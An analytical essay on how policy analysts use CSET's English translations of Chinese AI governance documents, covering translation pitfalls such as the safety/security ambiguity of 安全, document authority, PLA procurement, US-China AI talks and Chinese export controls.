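# How analysts of China's AI governance and safety use CSET's translations

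## What CSET's translations give an analyst

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) is a policy research organisation at Georgetown University in Washington, D.C. It publishes its own studies and English translations of Chinese documents on technology, including Communist Party and government plans, regulations, technical standards, think-tank reports and scholars' articles. Researchers, congressional witnesses and people who work on AI safety cite these translations when judging China's intentions on AI regulation, military use of AI and cooperation with other countries. How much an official document can prove about intentions is disputed. Readers who don't know Chinese need an English text, and some idea of how far to trust it, before they can take part in that dispute.

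In CSET's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), interim director Helen Toner writes that the centre was founded in 2019 and that foreign-language skills are among the things it has relied on from the beginning. Its donors in 2025 included Google.org, the former Google chief Eric Schmidt and the Hewlett Foundation. The report has no figure for translations, and CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) mentions only "dozens of translations" that year, alongside more than 80 pieces of analysis. The translations' file names include numbers that give a better idea of the scale. CSET's *Outline of the People's Republic of China 14th Five-Year Plan*, a version of the main national planning document for 2021 to 2025, is numbered 284, and its *Proposal of the Central Committee of the Chinese Communist Party* (2026) is numbered 660. If CSET numbers its translations in order, the series had passed 650 by February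 2026. CSET also publishes Translation Snapshots, short posts that group translations on one theme and summarise each. One of them (CSET, 2023) covers seven Chinese white papers on the AI industry.

Analysts rely on such work partly because of the language barrier and partly because other ways of learning about Chinese policy have narrowed. Tanner Greer, who directs a rival translation project, told Kennelly in an interview in *Parsing China* that outsiders cannot enter most archives, officials no longer grant interviews and even a visa is hard to get. Analysts are left largely with what the Party and the government choose to publish.

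### The parts of a translation

CSET's *Opinions of the State Council on Deepening the Implementation* (2025) translates the AI Plus Opinions, a State Council policy of August 2025 on spreading AI across the economy, society and government. It opens with a three-sentence summary in CSET's own words. The summary helps readers decide whether to continue, but analysts should not cite it as the Chinese government's position. CSET's summaries can also contain errors. Its summary of the 2025 Party Proposal twice names the Fifth Plenum (a full meeting of the Party's Central Committee) as the meeting that approved the document, but the translation below it gives the Fourth.

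The title in both languages and the issuing body come next, with a line explaining that the State Council is the executive branch of China's government. This matters because these Opinions are instructions to the bodies below the State Council, although "opinions" sounds like advice in English. The State Council addressed them to every provincial government and to all its own ministries and commissions, and gave them a document number.

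The source entry shows that the State Council settled the text on August 21, 2025 and released it on August 26, so an analyst can tell whether it came before or after a speech, rule or foreign announcement to which it might be a response. The entry also links to the government's website and to a copy at Perma.cc, an archiving service. If officials later edit or remove the page, anyone who reads Chinese or has translation software can still check a doubtful sentence against the copy. The source entry is probably the most useful line in the header for an analyst whose argument depends on one phrase.

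A contractor, Etcetera Language Group, made the translation, and Ben Murphy, CSET's translation manager, edited it. According to his CSET staff biography, *Ben Murphy*, he worked at the Central Intelligence Agency for 14 years as a linguist, analyst and editor before joining the centre, and he belongs to the American Translators' Association. His CIA career will make some readers trust the translation and others cautious about it, but all of them know who is responsible for the wording, and CSET publishes an address for corrections.

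In the text, CSET puts the Chinese in brackets after terms that have no settled English translation, such as 智能体 for "intelligent agents", and adds four translator's notes. One explains "East-West Compute Transfer" as a scheme to build computing power in western China, where land and electricity are relatively cheap, for data centres along the east coast. Notes in other translations link related documents. In CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative* (2026), a plan for putting AI into factories, a note links back to the AI Plus Opinions, so a reader can follow the policy from the State Council down to the ministries. CSET also uses notes to say what it does not know. The Party Proposal mentions goals that the Chinese military should reach by its centenary in 2027, but CSET says it has seen no authoritative statement that lists or clearly defines them,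 so an analyst should not cite them as a known target.

### Safety, security and 安全

The note most relevant to AI safety is about the word 安全 (anquan), which means both safety and security. CSET defines safety as protection from accidental harm and security as protection from deliberate harm. It says its translators use their discretion in choosing "safety", "security" or "safety and security".

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether Beijing worries about AI accidents, meaning unintended harm, from a false medical answer to a system that its operators cannot control. The relevant passage in the AI Plus Opinions is item 14, under the heading "Boost security capability levels". There the State Council calls for work against the risks of black-box models, hallucinations (confident false output) and algorithmic bias, and for systems of monitoring, early warning and emergency response. None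 of those three risks involves an attacker, so they are safety problems in the ordinary English sense, although the English heading suggests hackers and spies. An analyst who searches the translation for "safety" will instead find a passage on using AI for workplace inspections, disaster prevention and public security, which is almost entirely about AI as a tool of protection rather than a source of danger.

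A translator who writes "safety" throughout can cause the opposite mistake. Readers may credit the government with a concern about accidents when the officials who wrote the sentence had public order or foreign interference in mind. CSET attaches its note only once in the AI Plus Opinions, so readers have to remember it when the word appears again. Analysts can look to the risks a passage lists to judge which meaning applies. If it lists none, the text does not settle which meaning its drafters intended, and a firm claim either way is over-reading, which means drawing a stronger conclusion than the document's wording, status and context support.

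### Which documents carry weight

Status depends on who issued a document and at what stage. The types below run roughly from the most authoritative to the least.

| Type | Example | What it commits the state to | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party Central Committee and State Council documents | 2025 Party Proposal; AI Plus Opinions | Direction and priorities that lower bodies must take up | Budgets, methods and most duties for companies |
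| Ministry plans | "AI + Manufacturing" plan | Tasks and targets for the ministries that signed | Whether they meet the targets |
| Binding rules | 2023 measures on generative AI services | Duties that regulators can enforce | How strictly they enforce them |
| Technical standards | National standards on AI security | A common benchmark; only mandatory standards bind by themselves | Whether firms follow the voluntary ones |
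| Drafts for comment | A proposed standard open to public reaction | Nothing yet | Whether the final text keeps the wording, or appears at all |
| Scholars' articles and think-tank papers | 2021 white paper on trustworthy AI | Nothing | Whether any official agrees |

Documents with more political authority do not always have more legal force. A ministry's rule ranks well below a State Council policy such as the AI Plus Opinions, but a regulator can punish a company for breaking the rule and has little basis in the Opinions for doing so. Lower-ranking documents also tend to be more detailed. The "AI + Manufacturing" plan, issued by eight central bodies, includes targets that an outsider can later check, such as 1,000 industrial AI agents by 2027.

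The Five-Year Plan shows how a text gains status as it moves toward adoption. The Central Committee adopted its Proposal in October 2025, and officials then expanded it into a fuller plan. The national legislature approved that plan on March 12, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), and it guides other economic, industrial and technology policies. Drafts circulate before the vote. Pekingnology's *Select translations of the 14th FYP (2021-2025) and Objectives through 2035*, written at the same stage of the previous plan, notes that only the adopted version is final and legally binding.

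English labels hide some of this. The full plan is titled "outline", which sounds preliminary, but CSET points out that Beijing has used that word for the longest and most authoritative versions of its earlier plans. "Plan" also sounds firmer than it should. The Tony Blair Institute's *What to Expect From China's New Five-Year Plan* says the Chinese word changed in 2006 from *jihua* to *guihua*, a move from prescription towards guidance, while the English word stayed the same.

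Analysts can easily overstate the authority of sources at the bottom of the table. In the 2021 white paper, a think tank under the industry ministry and another under the e-commerce company JD recommended a cautious approach to research on artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. The recommendation is good evidence that the idea was circulating among well-connected experts, but it is not government policy. CSET presents the white papers as insight into expert views.

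### When Beijing supplies its own English

The Chinese government publishes free official English versions of many of its statements. The best evidence that independent translations are still worth having comes from *What's Lost in Translation?*, by the political scientist Sabine Mokry. It compares the Chinese and official English versions of passages on the government's world view, goals and means, drawn from 91 speeches and policy documents on foreign affairs from 2013 to 2019.

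Mokry sorted the differences into three types. Minor differences don't affect the meaning, as when "international situation" becomes "world". Differences in degree keep the meaning but change its strength, as when "push forward the establishment of" a community of shared future becomes "build". Substantive differences change the meaning. In one policy paper, the Chinese text places the United Nations at the core of the "current" system of global governance, but the English omits "current", which removes the hint that the system might be replaced.

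More than half of the documents differed in some way between Chinese and English, and almost half had at least one difference of degree or substance. Mokry judged that 91 per cent of the substantive differences, and 68 per cent of those in degree, altered the intentions that China signalled. In 70 per cent of the substantive cases, the Chinese text showed more ambition at odds with existing international norms than the English did. The reports to Party Congresses, the most authoritative texts in the set, all contained differences. For example, the 2017 report states in Chinese that the government means to accelerate the transformation of global governance, but in English only that it has encouraged an evolution.

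These figures come from diplomacy, where foreign readers are part of the audience, and they depend on Mokry's own classification, so it would be rash to apply the percentages to domestic AI policy. The Party's 2025 Proposal, which covers AI among many other subjects, is a closer case. Xinhua, the state press agency, published an English version, *Recommendations of the Central Committee of the Communist Party of China* (2025), on the same day as the Chinese. In the first note to its own translation, CSET objects that Xinhua's English "glosses over much of the nuance of the Chinese version", and gives this as its reason for retranslating the text with heavy annotation. CSET labels the remark as its translation manager's opinion, and the note contains no examples, but CSET links to archived copies of both the Chinese and Xinhua's English so that readers can compare them.

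The official English translation is still worth keeping. Bell (2022) argues in *'Translators and traitors'* that Foreign Ministry translations may sometimes be closer to what Chinese diplomats actually tell other governments, because they are less shaped by concern for image at home. An analyst with both versions can ask what Beijing wanted each audience to hear.

### Other translators, human and machine

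CSET is one of several sources of translations. DigiChina, which began at the think tank New America and later moved to Stanford University, translates and annotates Chinese digital policy. CSET refers readers to a DigiChina article on a disputed term that CSET translates as "cyber powerhouse". The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) runs Interpret: China, which covers a wider range of subjects. Its criteria for choosing texts include their authors' affiliations, how widely they are cited and whether they represent the official line or a novel argument. *The discursive construction of China in US institutional translation (1979–2025)*, a study of 335 Interpret: China texts, attributes their slant more to selection and framing than to mistranslation. ChinAI, a newsletter by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, gives more space to Chinese researchers, journalists and companies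 than to the state. AI models now produce full-length translations too. Sinocism, a newsletter on Chinese politics, published *China's 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, a bilingual text of the whole plan that credits Claude Cowork, an AI tool made by Anthropic.

A free machine translation tool and the archived Chinese page are usually enough to check a suspicious official sentence. Mokry ran the Chinese documents through Google Translate and DeepL and found that both exposed every difference in degree. Google Translate also exposed 94.7 per cent of the substantive differences, and DeepL 97.4 per cent. AI has improved greatly since. The Sinocism version also prints the Chinese beside the English, which CSET's does not.

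The one substantive difference that both tools missed concerned 大国 (*daguo*), literally "big country", which can also mean "great power". A human editor's habits still show in CSET's translation, which explains in a note that the word is translated as "great power" in the general geopolitical sense and as "power" for a particular kind, such as a science and technology power. The Sinocism text uses "major-country" in one passage and "great power" in another, without explanation. In the plan's Chinese text, relations between great powers drive the international situation. In the AI version, the "transformation" of those relations affects it, but the Chinese printed alongside has no word for "transformation". CSET's "new and old dynamic conversion" is awkward English, but CSET adds that the phrase refers to replacing outmoded industries with more advanced ones. The AI version has "new-and-old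 kinetic energy transition", which a newcomer could easily think refers to power generation.

The translation of 安全, which can mean "safety" or "security", is again a problem. CSET's translation of the Party Proposal refers to strengthening rule of law, ethics, integrity and "security" in science and technology. The AI translation of the plan that followed uses "safety" for a nearly identical Chinese phrase. A reader who compared the two in English might conclude that Beijing had begun to worry about accidents over the winter. CSET's note on the word would prevent this mistake, but the Sinocism text has no such note at that point. Its header also lacks a link or date for the Chinese source. The preface treats the version that the legislature would approve and Xinhua would publish as authoritative, so the model probably worked from the draft.

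## The case for reading official documents as evidence of intentions

The Chinese government writes most of its plans and policies for the officials who have to carry them out. Leaders can flatter foreign diplomats with little consequence, but if they misled their own ministries about what they wanted, they would get the wrong results. In the AI Plus Opinions, for example, the State Council (2025) puts the National Development and Reform Commission, China's main planning agency, in charge of coordination, and tells every region and department to ensure "effective execution and tangible results". The Opinions are evidence of intention in roughly the way that a manager's written instructions are, even if the staff are slow to follow them.

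Officials also attach money to their plans, and outsiders can check whether it was spent. Luong (2024), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, compared actual spending on research and development with the 14th Five-Year Plan's goal of more than 7 per cent growth a year. In 2022, spending rose 10 per cent to more than 3 trillion yuan ($421 billion). The figure comes from China's own statistics bureau, and one good year doesn't prove that the plan caused the increase, but spending would probably have looked different if nobody had meant to fund the plan.

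Government plans can also influence people who aren't ordered to follow them. Luong told the commission that for many Chinese venture capital investors, following the government's signals is probably the best strategy. Local officials can be too eager to follow the plans. Luong quotes a market research firm that found that many regions set up AI industry funds despite having few local AI companies. This was wasteful, but it would be hard to explain if officials thought the plans were only for show.

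Changes between drafts are another kind of evidence. If a phrase appears or disappears between a draft for comment and the revised text, somebody decided to add or remove it, and a reader who has only the last version can't see that decision.

### Regulation: a passage that disappeared

The best-known example of draft comparison in AI safety involves TC260, a committee of China's national standards body. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to test their models and submit them to the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator and censor, before offering them to the public. TC260 wrote the requirements for these tests, so its wording affects what companies must do to get a model approved.

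*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, an October 2024 report, surveys government-linked Chinese institutions that do similar work to the American and British AI safety institutes. It uses CSET's translation of technical guidance that TC260 published in February 2024. (CSET has "Safety" in the title where the official English has "security"; 安全 can mean either.) In the guidance's general principles, TC260 encouraged companies to pay attention to "long-term risks", meaning AI that deceives people, copies itself or improves itself, and the misuse of AI for cyberattacks or for making biological or chemical weapons. In May 2024 the committee released the first draft of a national standard based on the guidance. A national standard has more authority than technical guidance, and this draft left the passage out.

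The comparison doesn't show that Beijing had lost interest in extreme risks. The February guidance set out tests for bias, privacy violations, copyright infringement and politically forbidden content, but none for the long-term risks, so a company could have passed every test without considering deception or bioweapons. The committee had therefore dropped only advice that no company was required to follow.

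Four months later, in September 2024, the same committee published version 1.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of human control over advanced AI and the danger that AI will make chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons easier to obtain. The Framework is voluntary and gives no specific guidance on how to carry out its recommendations. Together, the three texts suggest that in 2024 the committee was willing to name extreme risks in non-binding documents but was not yet ready to test companies for them. It may have held back because it thought the risks too remote, or because it wanted a standard that contained only things an assessor could measure.

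Officials' silence about an aim is weak evidence that they have dropped it. Dohmen (2025), in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, notes that public discussion in China of Made in China 2025, a plan for ten strategic industries, has faded since 2018, but its core objectives remain central to policy.

In the TC260 comparison, *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites CSET's translation for the February guidance but the committee's Chinese notice for the May draft, so an analyst who had read only the translation would not have known that the committee had removed the passage. The comparison also stops at the first draft of the standard. In late 2026 that draft for comment is more than two years old, and anyone citing it as Beijing's current position would need to check what the committee has published since.

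Analysts can check the wording of official documents against what Chinese institutions test for. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank under the industry ministry, put 7,343 questions to eight language models in early 2024. One of the test's twelve categories was "anti-human tendencies", alongside gender bias, pornographic content and corporate confidentiality. This is weak evidence that worries about hostile AI had reached a body close to government, because, as *Chinese AISI Counterparts* points out, it is unclear what the category measures. It could cover a model's hidden aims or only replies that would alarm users. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-funded laboratory, has a test platform whose "safety and values" section includes content that "maliciously slanders the CCP", meaning the Communist Party. A Chinese commitment to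 safety testing can therefore include much that a British or American safety institute would not count as safety.

### Military use: from plans to purchase requests

Published plans are less useful on military AI. They do reveal a general policy of military-civil fusion, Beijing's term for joining civilian and military technology so that the armed forces can draw on commercial companies. Luong gives the example of a 2020 contract that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, awarded to the AI company 4Paradigm for software to support decisions and help people work with machines. But an analyst can't learn from the general policy which technology the PLA wants, or what for. The AI Plus Opinions do not mention the armed forces, beyond a general phrase about using AI in "maintaining and shaping national security", but this doesn't show that the campaign has no military side.

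*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) uses purchasing documents instead. In these requests for proposals, the PLA describes something it wants and invites companies to bid. They have the same advantage as instructions to officials, but to a greater degree, because a buyer who misdescribes what it needs will probably get the wrong product. The three CSET researchers collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests from January 2023 to December 2024. They think the PLA was so open, even about sensitive subjects, because it wanted to reach companies that had not worked for it before.

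People could not have translated that many documents by hand in a reasonable time. The researchers picked out the AI-related requests using keywords and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which also translated them into English. They then read a large subset and checked the translations against the Chinese. Their definition of "AI-related" includes data collection, autonomous vehicles and virtual reality, so 9,000 is not a count of AI weapons. They found no requests for major weapons systems.

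Much of what the PLA asked for would help commanders make decisions. Some requests were for systems that collect news, social media posts and business data to predict unrest and political tension abroad or at home. Others were for help with choosing targets, and one was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. Probasco and colleagues suggest that the PLA wants such tools partly because it distrusts its officers' judgement. They also found many requests for ways to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American satellites, and others for making and detecting deepfakes. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was experimenting rather than making large purchases.

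Probasco and colleagues write that in these documents "Beijing is backing up its words with concrete steps". This seems right, but they also make clear that the requests only show what parts of the PLA wanted to try in 2023 and 2024, not whether any company delivered a working system or whether any unit uses one. CSET's earlier study *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) examined nearly 350 contracts that the PLA and state-owned defence companies awarded in 2020. Signed contracts are better evidence of an intention to pay than requests are, but there were far fewer contracts to study.

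Readers also have to take more on trust than they do with a CSET translation. The requests are no longer online, and because the material is sensitive, the researchers quote from them without citing them individually. Readers who doubt a phrase have no archived Chinese page to check it against, though the researchers invite them to write with questions.

Analysts have already used these documents in the debate over export controls. Some of the requests are for advanced chips designed by the American companies Nvidia and AMD, and in April 2026 the Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (2026) drew on the same research. A year earlier, Dohmen had told the commission that export controls would do little to slow the PLA's use of AI, because most weapons run on older chips and the PLA can largely meet its other needs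 with Chinese-made, smuggled or less powerful imported ones. Both positions could be correct, since a request for an Nvidia chip is good evidence that a unit wanted one but doesn't show how much worse off the unit would be without it.

### Cooperation: stated aims and conduct

Most of the AI Plus Opinions concern China itself. The State Council wants the "penetration rate" of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence) to exceed 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030, and wants China to have fully entered an "intelligent economy and smart society" by 2035. The targets are good evidence of priorities, since a government is unlikely to set a 90 per cent target for something it considers marginal. They are less useful for measuring success, because the Opinions do not specify whether 70 per cent refers to people, companies or devices.

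In a shorter section about other countries, the State Council describes AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity" and promises to help developing countries build up their own capabilities. It supports the United Nations as the "primary channel" for governing AI and calls for countries to "jointly assess and actively respond to AI application risks", so that AI is "safe, reliable, and controllable". *Chinese AISI Counterparts* cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who found that the Party has historically used this phrase mostly about national security and China's sovereign control over AI, and less about whether people can control a particular system.

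Open source, meaning models and tools that anyone can download and adapt, appears in both the international and domestic sections. In the domestic sections, the State Council encourages universities to give students course credit for contributing to open-source projects and to recognise such work by their staff. These measures are small, but someone could check whether universities have adopted them, whereas a phrase like "public good" is too vague to check in this way.

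China's conduct on open source fits the text. Lohn (2026), in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, told the same commission that Chinese companies had overtaken American ones in open models, and that even major American companies use them. But Lohn explains this as a contest for reach, in which free models that are good enough for most purposes take business from American companies and reduce the leverage the United States would have as the world's main supplier. A government would encourage companies to release free models whether it wanted to share AI with the world or dominate the market, so the releases confirm that the support for open source was real but don't show which motive matters more.

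Talks between China and the United States are a harder test of the promise to assess risks jointly.

- On September 20 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, export controls on chips were not part of the discussion and Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted.
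- On September 24 China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue within their regular trade consultations, as Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported.
- By September 25 the two presidents had finished a summit in Washington without a formal AI agreement, as Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, noted.
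- On September 26 both governments announced that they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November. The Chinese statement was one page long and light on detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep them under human oversight (EconoTimes, *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models*, 2026). A week later, the talks were still due that month, and neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

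The agreement gives some support to reading the Opinions as evidence of Beijing's intentions. Beijing said that it wanted countries to assess AI risks together, and a year later it agreed to talk about them with its main rival. But the United States proposed the channel, so this is evidence that Beijing was willing to talk, not that it sought the talks. An analyst could not have predicted the channel from the Opinions, which mention neither the United States nor incident alerts. An analyst who took "primary channel" to mean that Beijing would discuss AI risks only at the United Nations would have been wrong. The State Council also wrote of "application" risks, which suggests harm from the way people use AI, while Bessent's agenda includes the models themselves, before anyone uses them. If Chinese officials accept that agenda in practice, they will have gone further than the Opinions committed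 them to in August 2025.

### How witnesses before Congress use the translations

Luong, Dohmen and Lohn all testified before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. Some of their footnotes cite a translation for a fact that the witness could have found elsewhere. Others cite a translation that the argument depends on, so the conclusion would fail if the document turned out to mean something else.

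| Witness | CSET translation | Use | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luong, February 2024 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Research spending goal; plans for the STAR Market, Shanghai's technology stock exchange | Supports facts |
| Luong, February 2024 | 14th Five-Year Plan | Aim of using government investment to draw in private money | Carries the claim about the aim; other evidence shows the practice |
| Luong, February 2024 | October 2023 draft of the generative AI safety requirements | Prediction about training data | Carries the argument |
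| Dohmen, February 2025 | Made in China 2025 | Target industries and milestones | Supports facts |
| Dohmen, February 2025 | Budget of the Chinese Academy of Sciences | Size of the Academy | Supports a fact |
| Dohmen, February 2025 | The Academy's plan for 2016 to 2020 | Claim that turning research into business is central to its mission | Carries the argument |
| Lohn, April 2026 | None | | |

Luong's prediction about training data is the clearest example of an argument that depends on a translation. In the October 2023 draft, the standards committee proposed that developers should not train on a source if more than 5 per cent of its content was "illegal and unhealthy information". Luong inferred that companies would probably choose state-approved material, such as articles from state media, to stay under the limit. The inference is sensible, but it depends on a number in a draft for comment,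 and the committee published its finished guidance in the same month as the testimony. The argument's most important claim therefore relied on the least authoritative document, although Luong did tell the commission that it was a draft.

Dohmen used an old document to support a claim about the present. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a huge state research organisation, planned to incubate more than 5,000 companies between 2016 and 2020, and Dohmen's 2025 testimony cites this as evidence of the Academy's mission "today". The expired plan would be weak evidence by itself, but Dohmen adds that Lenovo and the speech-recognition company iFLYTEK both grew out of the Academy, and that one of its investment firms had put money into more than 470 technology companies by April 2024. The plan shows what the Academy intended to do, and the investments make it reasonable to think that it still intends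 to. Dohmen cites no CSET translations in the part of the testimony about export controls.

Lohn makes some of the strongest claims about China's intentions but cites none of CSET's translations to support them. The evidence is mostly what China has done. Beijing blocks American AI services, and Chinese companies had bought none of the American chips that Washington had recently agreed to let them buy. Lohn cites an International Bar Association article for the rules Beijing imposes on its own AI developers. A reader can follow the argument but can't check the rules' wording from that footnote alone.

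All three witnesses work at CSET, so their footnotes are poor evidence of how widely other people use the series. CSET's analysts also use other translations. Luong cites DigiChina's translation of the 2017 AI plan, the State Council's strategy for leading the world in AI by 2030. The testimony uses China Law Translate, which specialises in Chinese legislation, for the binding rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI.

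## The case that plans are over-read and documents selectively translated

Critics of this kind of evidence say that analysts over-read Chinese documents and that translators choose documents that give English readers a skewed picture of China. Answering one complaint doesn't settle the other, because an analyst can over-read an accurate translation, or read every available translation carefully and still miss what nobody translated.

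### A wish list with money behind it

The people who first translated China's main AI strategy into English also warned against over-reading it. The State Council issued the plan in July 2017, and less than two weeks later its translators at DigiChina assessed it in *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017). Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a "Santa's list" because it had many goals and little detail on how to reach them except by spending money. Creemers thought that some phrases had no policy purpose and were there to soothe officials in a bureaucracy that needs consensus. An analyst who builds an argument on such a phrase may mistake a concession to another department for a policy.

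Creemers also warned against dismissing the plan as a paper exercise, because officials had committed political capital to it and the government would put considerable resources into carrying it out. But Creemers thought it wrong to see the plan as a ploy for world domination, because the Chinese side was mostly concerned with problems at home, such as the healthcare costs of an ageing population, city transport and unaccountable civil servants. Military modernisation was one goal among many.

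Two of the other translators, Paul Triolo and Graham Webster, thought that the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing influence and stood to gain from the plan, had driven it. The drafters tied AI to nearly every other major science programme and called for a new office inside the ministry. The Carnegie Endowment (2024), an American think tank, likewise found that mid-level officials, academics, technologists, journalists and policy researchers at technology companies all helped to shape China's rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, although the rules originated in the Party's long-standing worry about online content. "China intends" is therefore imprecise for many of these documents. A clause may reflect what the top leaders want, what one ministry wants or what several ministries could agree on, and the English text rarely shows which.

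The targets in the AI Plus Opinions raise the same problem. In *China's next five-year bet on AI*, a commentary for the German think tank MERICS, Arcesati treats the goals of 70 and 90 per cent penetration as aspirations. On this view, the central government uses them to show officials and companies where to direct their effort, and leaves the detailed roadmaps to ministries and provinces. If so, analysts would be wrong to forecast 70 per cent adoption from the Opinions, or to declare the policy a failure if adoption reaches only 60. Arcesati suggests that output per worker would be a better measure of success.

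### How one phrase became a plan for dominance

The most fully documented example of over-reading involves the US State Department and a translation that CSET did not make. In November 2020, the department's Policy Planning Staff published a study of China that quoted a 2013 speech by Xi Jinping. In the English version, Xi spoke of preparing for a time when China would "win the initiative and have the dominant position". The staff linked this to their conclusion that China seeks global hegemony. Hal Brands, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, cited the same words when arguing that the debate over China's long-term intentions was "growing stale".

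In *Translation Matters*, the Harvard political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston argues that the Chinese does not support this reading. The phrase is 赢得主动、赢得优势、赢得未来, literally "win the initiative, win the advantage, win the future". Chinese writers use the punctuation mark between the three items for lists. The grammar does not make one item a step towards the next, and the last item is the future, with no mention of a position. About a quarter of the newspaper articles Johnston surveyed put "advantage" before "initiative", and Xi varies the order too, which would be odd if the three were stages of a strategy.

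Johnston concedes that dictionaries give "dominant position" as one meaning of 优势 (*youshi*), but thinks a writer who meant this would probably have added the Chinese word for "position". Beijing's own translators have preferred milder English. The state newspaper China Daily used "gain initiative and advantages to win the future" in 2013, and the official English version of a Party Congress report used the same wording. A volume of Xi's collected statements uses "gain competitiveness". The official translations are weaker evidence than they look, because Mokry compared Chinese texts with their official English versions and found that the English often plays down Beijing's ambitions.

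The evidence from usage is much stronger. Chinese writers have applied the phrase to high technology in Hunan province, to students' education and to the development of Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia. Johnston found 24 items that used it on the website of the Central Party School, which trains senior officials. Their subjects ranged from Covid-19 to lazy young officials, and "have the dominant position" would make little sense in most of them.

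The State Department's reading also relied on a nearby phrase about building a socialism "superior to capitalism". Johnston traces the phrase to Deng Xiaoping, who said in 1987 that China would first have to get rid of poverty. More than 2,000 journal articles mention superior socialism and 692 use the "win" slogan, but only 36 use both in the same sentence or paragraph, and almost all of those quote Xi's speech. If the pairing were a code for a grand strategy, Party writers would presumably use it more often.

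Johnston concludes only that a better translation supports no particular view of China's long-term goals. The case that China has global ambitions therefore has to rest on other evidence, but the translation doesn't show that China has no wish to dominate. One of the uses on Johnston's own list presents the Belt and Road Initiative, China's overseas infrastructure programme, as a route to the long-term ideals of communism. CSIS published the article through Interpret: China and lists Brands among the project's advisers, so American translation projects are at least willing to publish criticism of their own members.

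Johnston's method partly answers the complaint. It uses hundreds of other Chinese texts to correct the reading of one, which would be pointless if official language carried no information. Johnston also wants experts to consult each other routinely about how to translate key phrases. On a smaller scale, analysts can search for a phrase in other Chinese documents before they build an argument on it. If the phrase also appears in articles about unrelated subjects, such as the city of Hohhot, it is probably a slogan.

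### Promises, rules and conduct

An accurate translation of a rule doesn't show whether companies obey it. In a December 2025 Translation Snapshot on China's safety standards for generative AI, CSET says it is unclear how far Chinese companies will follow the standards as they rush to develop new models. CSET writes that the standards "mandate" labelling and sampling procedures, then calls them "guidelines" in the next sentence. A reader who saw only the first of those sentences would think Chinese developers are more tightly controlled than CSET has evidence for.

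The State Council promised openness in the AI Plus Opinions, calling AI an international public good and encouraging open source, but anyone who took this as a promise to share everything was over-reading. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). On October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed new export controls on 23 AI technologies, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026).

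The details of the draft are closer to the promise than the headline is. Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, reported the ministry's explanation for Xinhua. It treats the main ways of taking AI abroad differently:

| What a Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Shares technology already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |
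| Serves foreign users through an app, a website or an API (a connection for other software) | Outside the controls |
| Releases controlled AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Near-automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model locally abroad in other cases | Within the controls |
| Exports technology for generating and mutating malicious code with AI | Prohibited |

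Past releases are outside the controls, but a company that wants to release controlled technology would need a licence, which officials could refuse. "Open source is exempt" would therefore be too strong a summary. Beijing is still letting companies share their models, but it now wants to be told beforehand. ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) reported that on October 22 a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said the AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas.

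The ministry's motives for the draft are harder to establish. It says that it wants to keep AI under human control and stop hostile groups from obtaining dangerous tools, and the ban on malicious code technology fits that aim. But the draft also adds 12 solar technologies to the export catalogue, and these raise no concern about losing human control. Protecting China's industrial lead is probably part of the catalogue's purpose, though it is unclear how much of the AI controls this explains.

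CSET has over-read this catalogue in one respect. Its summary of its translation of the previous version, CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export [July 2025]* (2025), says that adding battery technologies demonstrates China's confidence that it leads the world in them. That may be true, but a government could also restrict technologies because it feared losing its lead. CSET is more careful about procedure. The catalogue doesn't explain how officials decide whether a restricted technology may leave the country, and CSET tells readers that other laws and regulations cover this. An analyst with only the catalogue couldn't tell whether exporters of restricted technologies usually get a licence.

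The October announcement also complicates the usual advice about drafts for comment. The public could comment on the list until November 15, and the ministries may still change it. But exporters had to start registering covered transfers, including those already under way, on the day of the announcement. An analyst who set the whole document aside as a proposal would have missed this requirement.

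These are good reasons to read plans carefully and to give a document's status and context with any quotation, but they don't justify ignoring plans. An analyst who dismissed the State Council's support for open source as rhetoric would have had trouble explaining why the commerce ministry made such broad allowances for it in a set of export controls.

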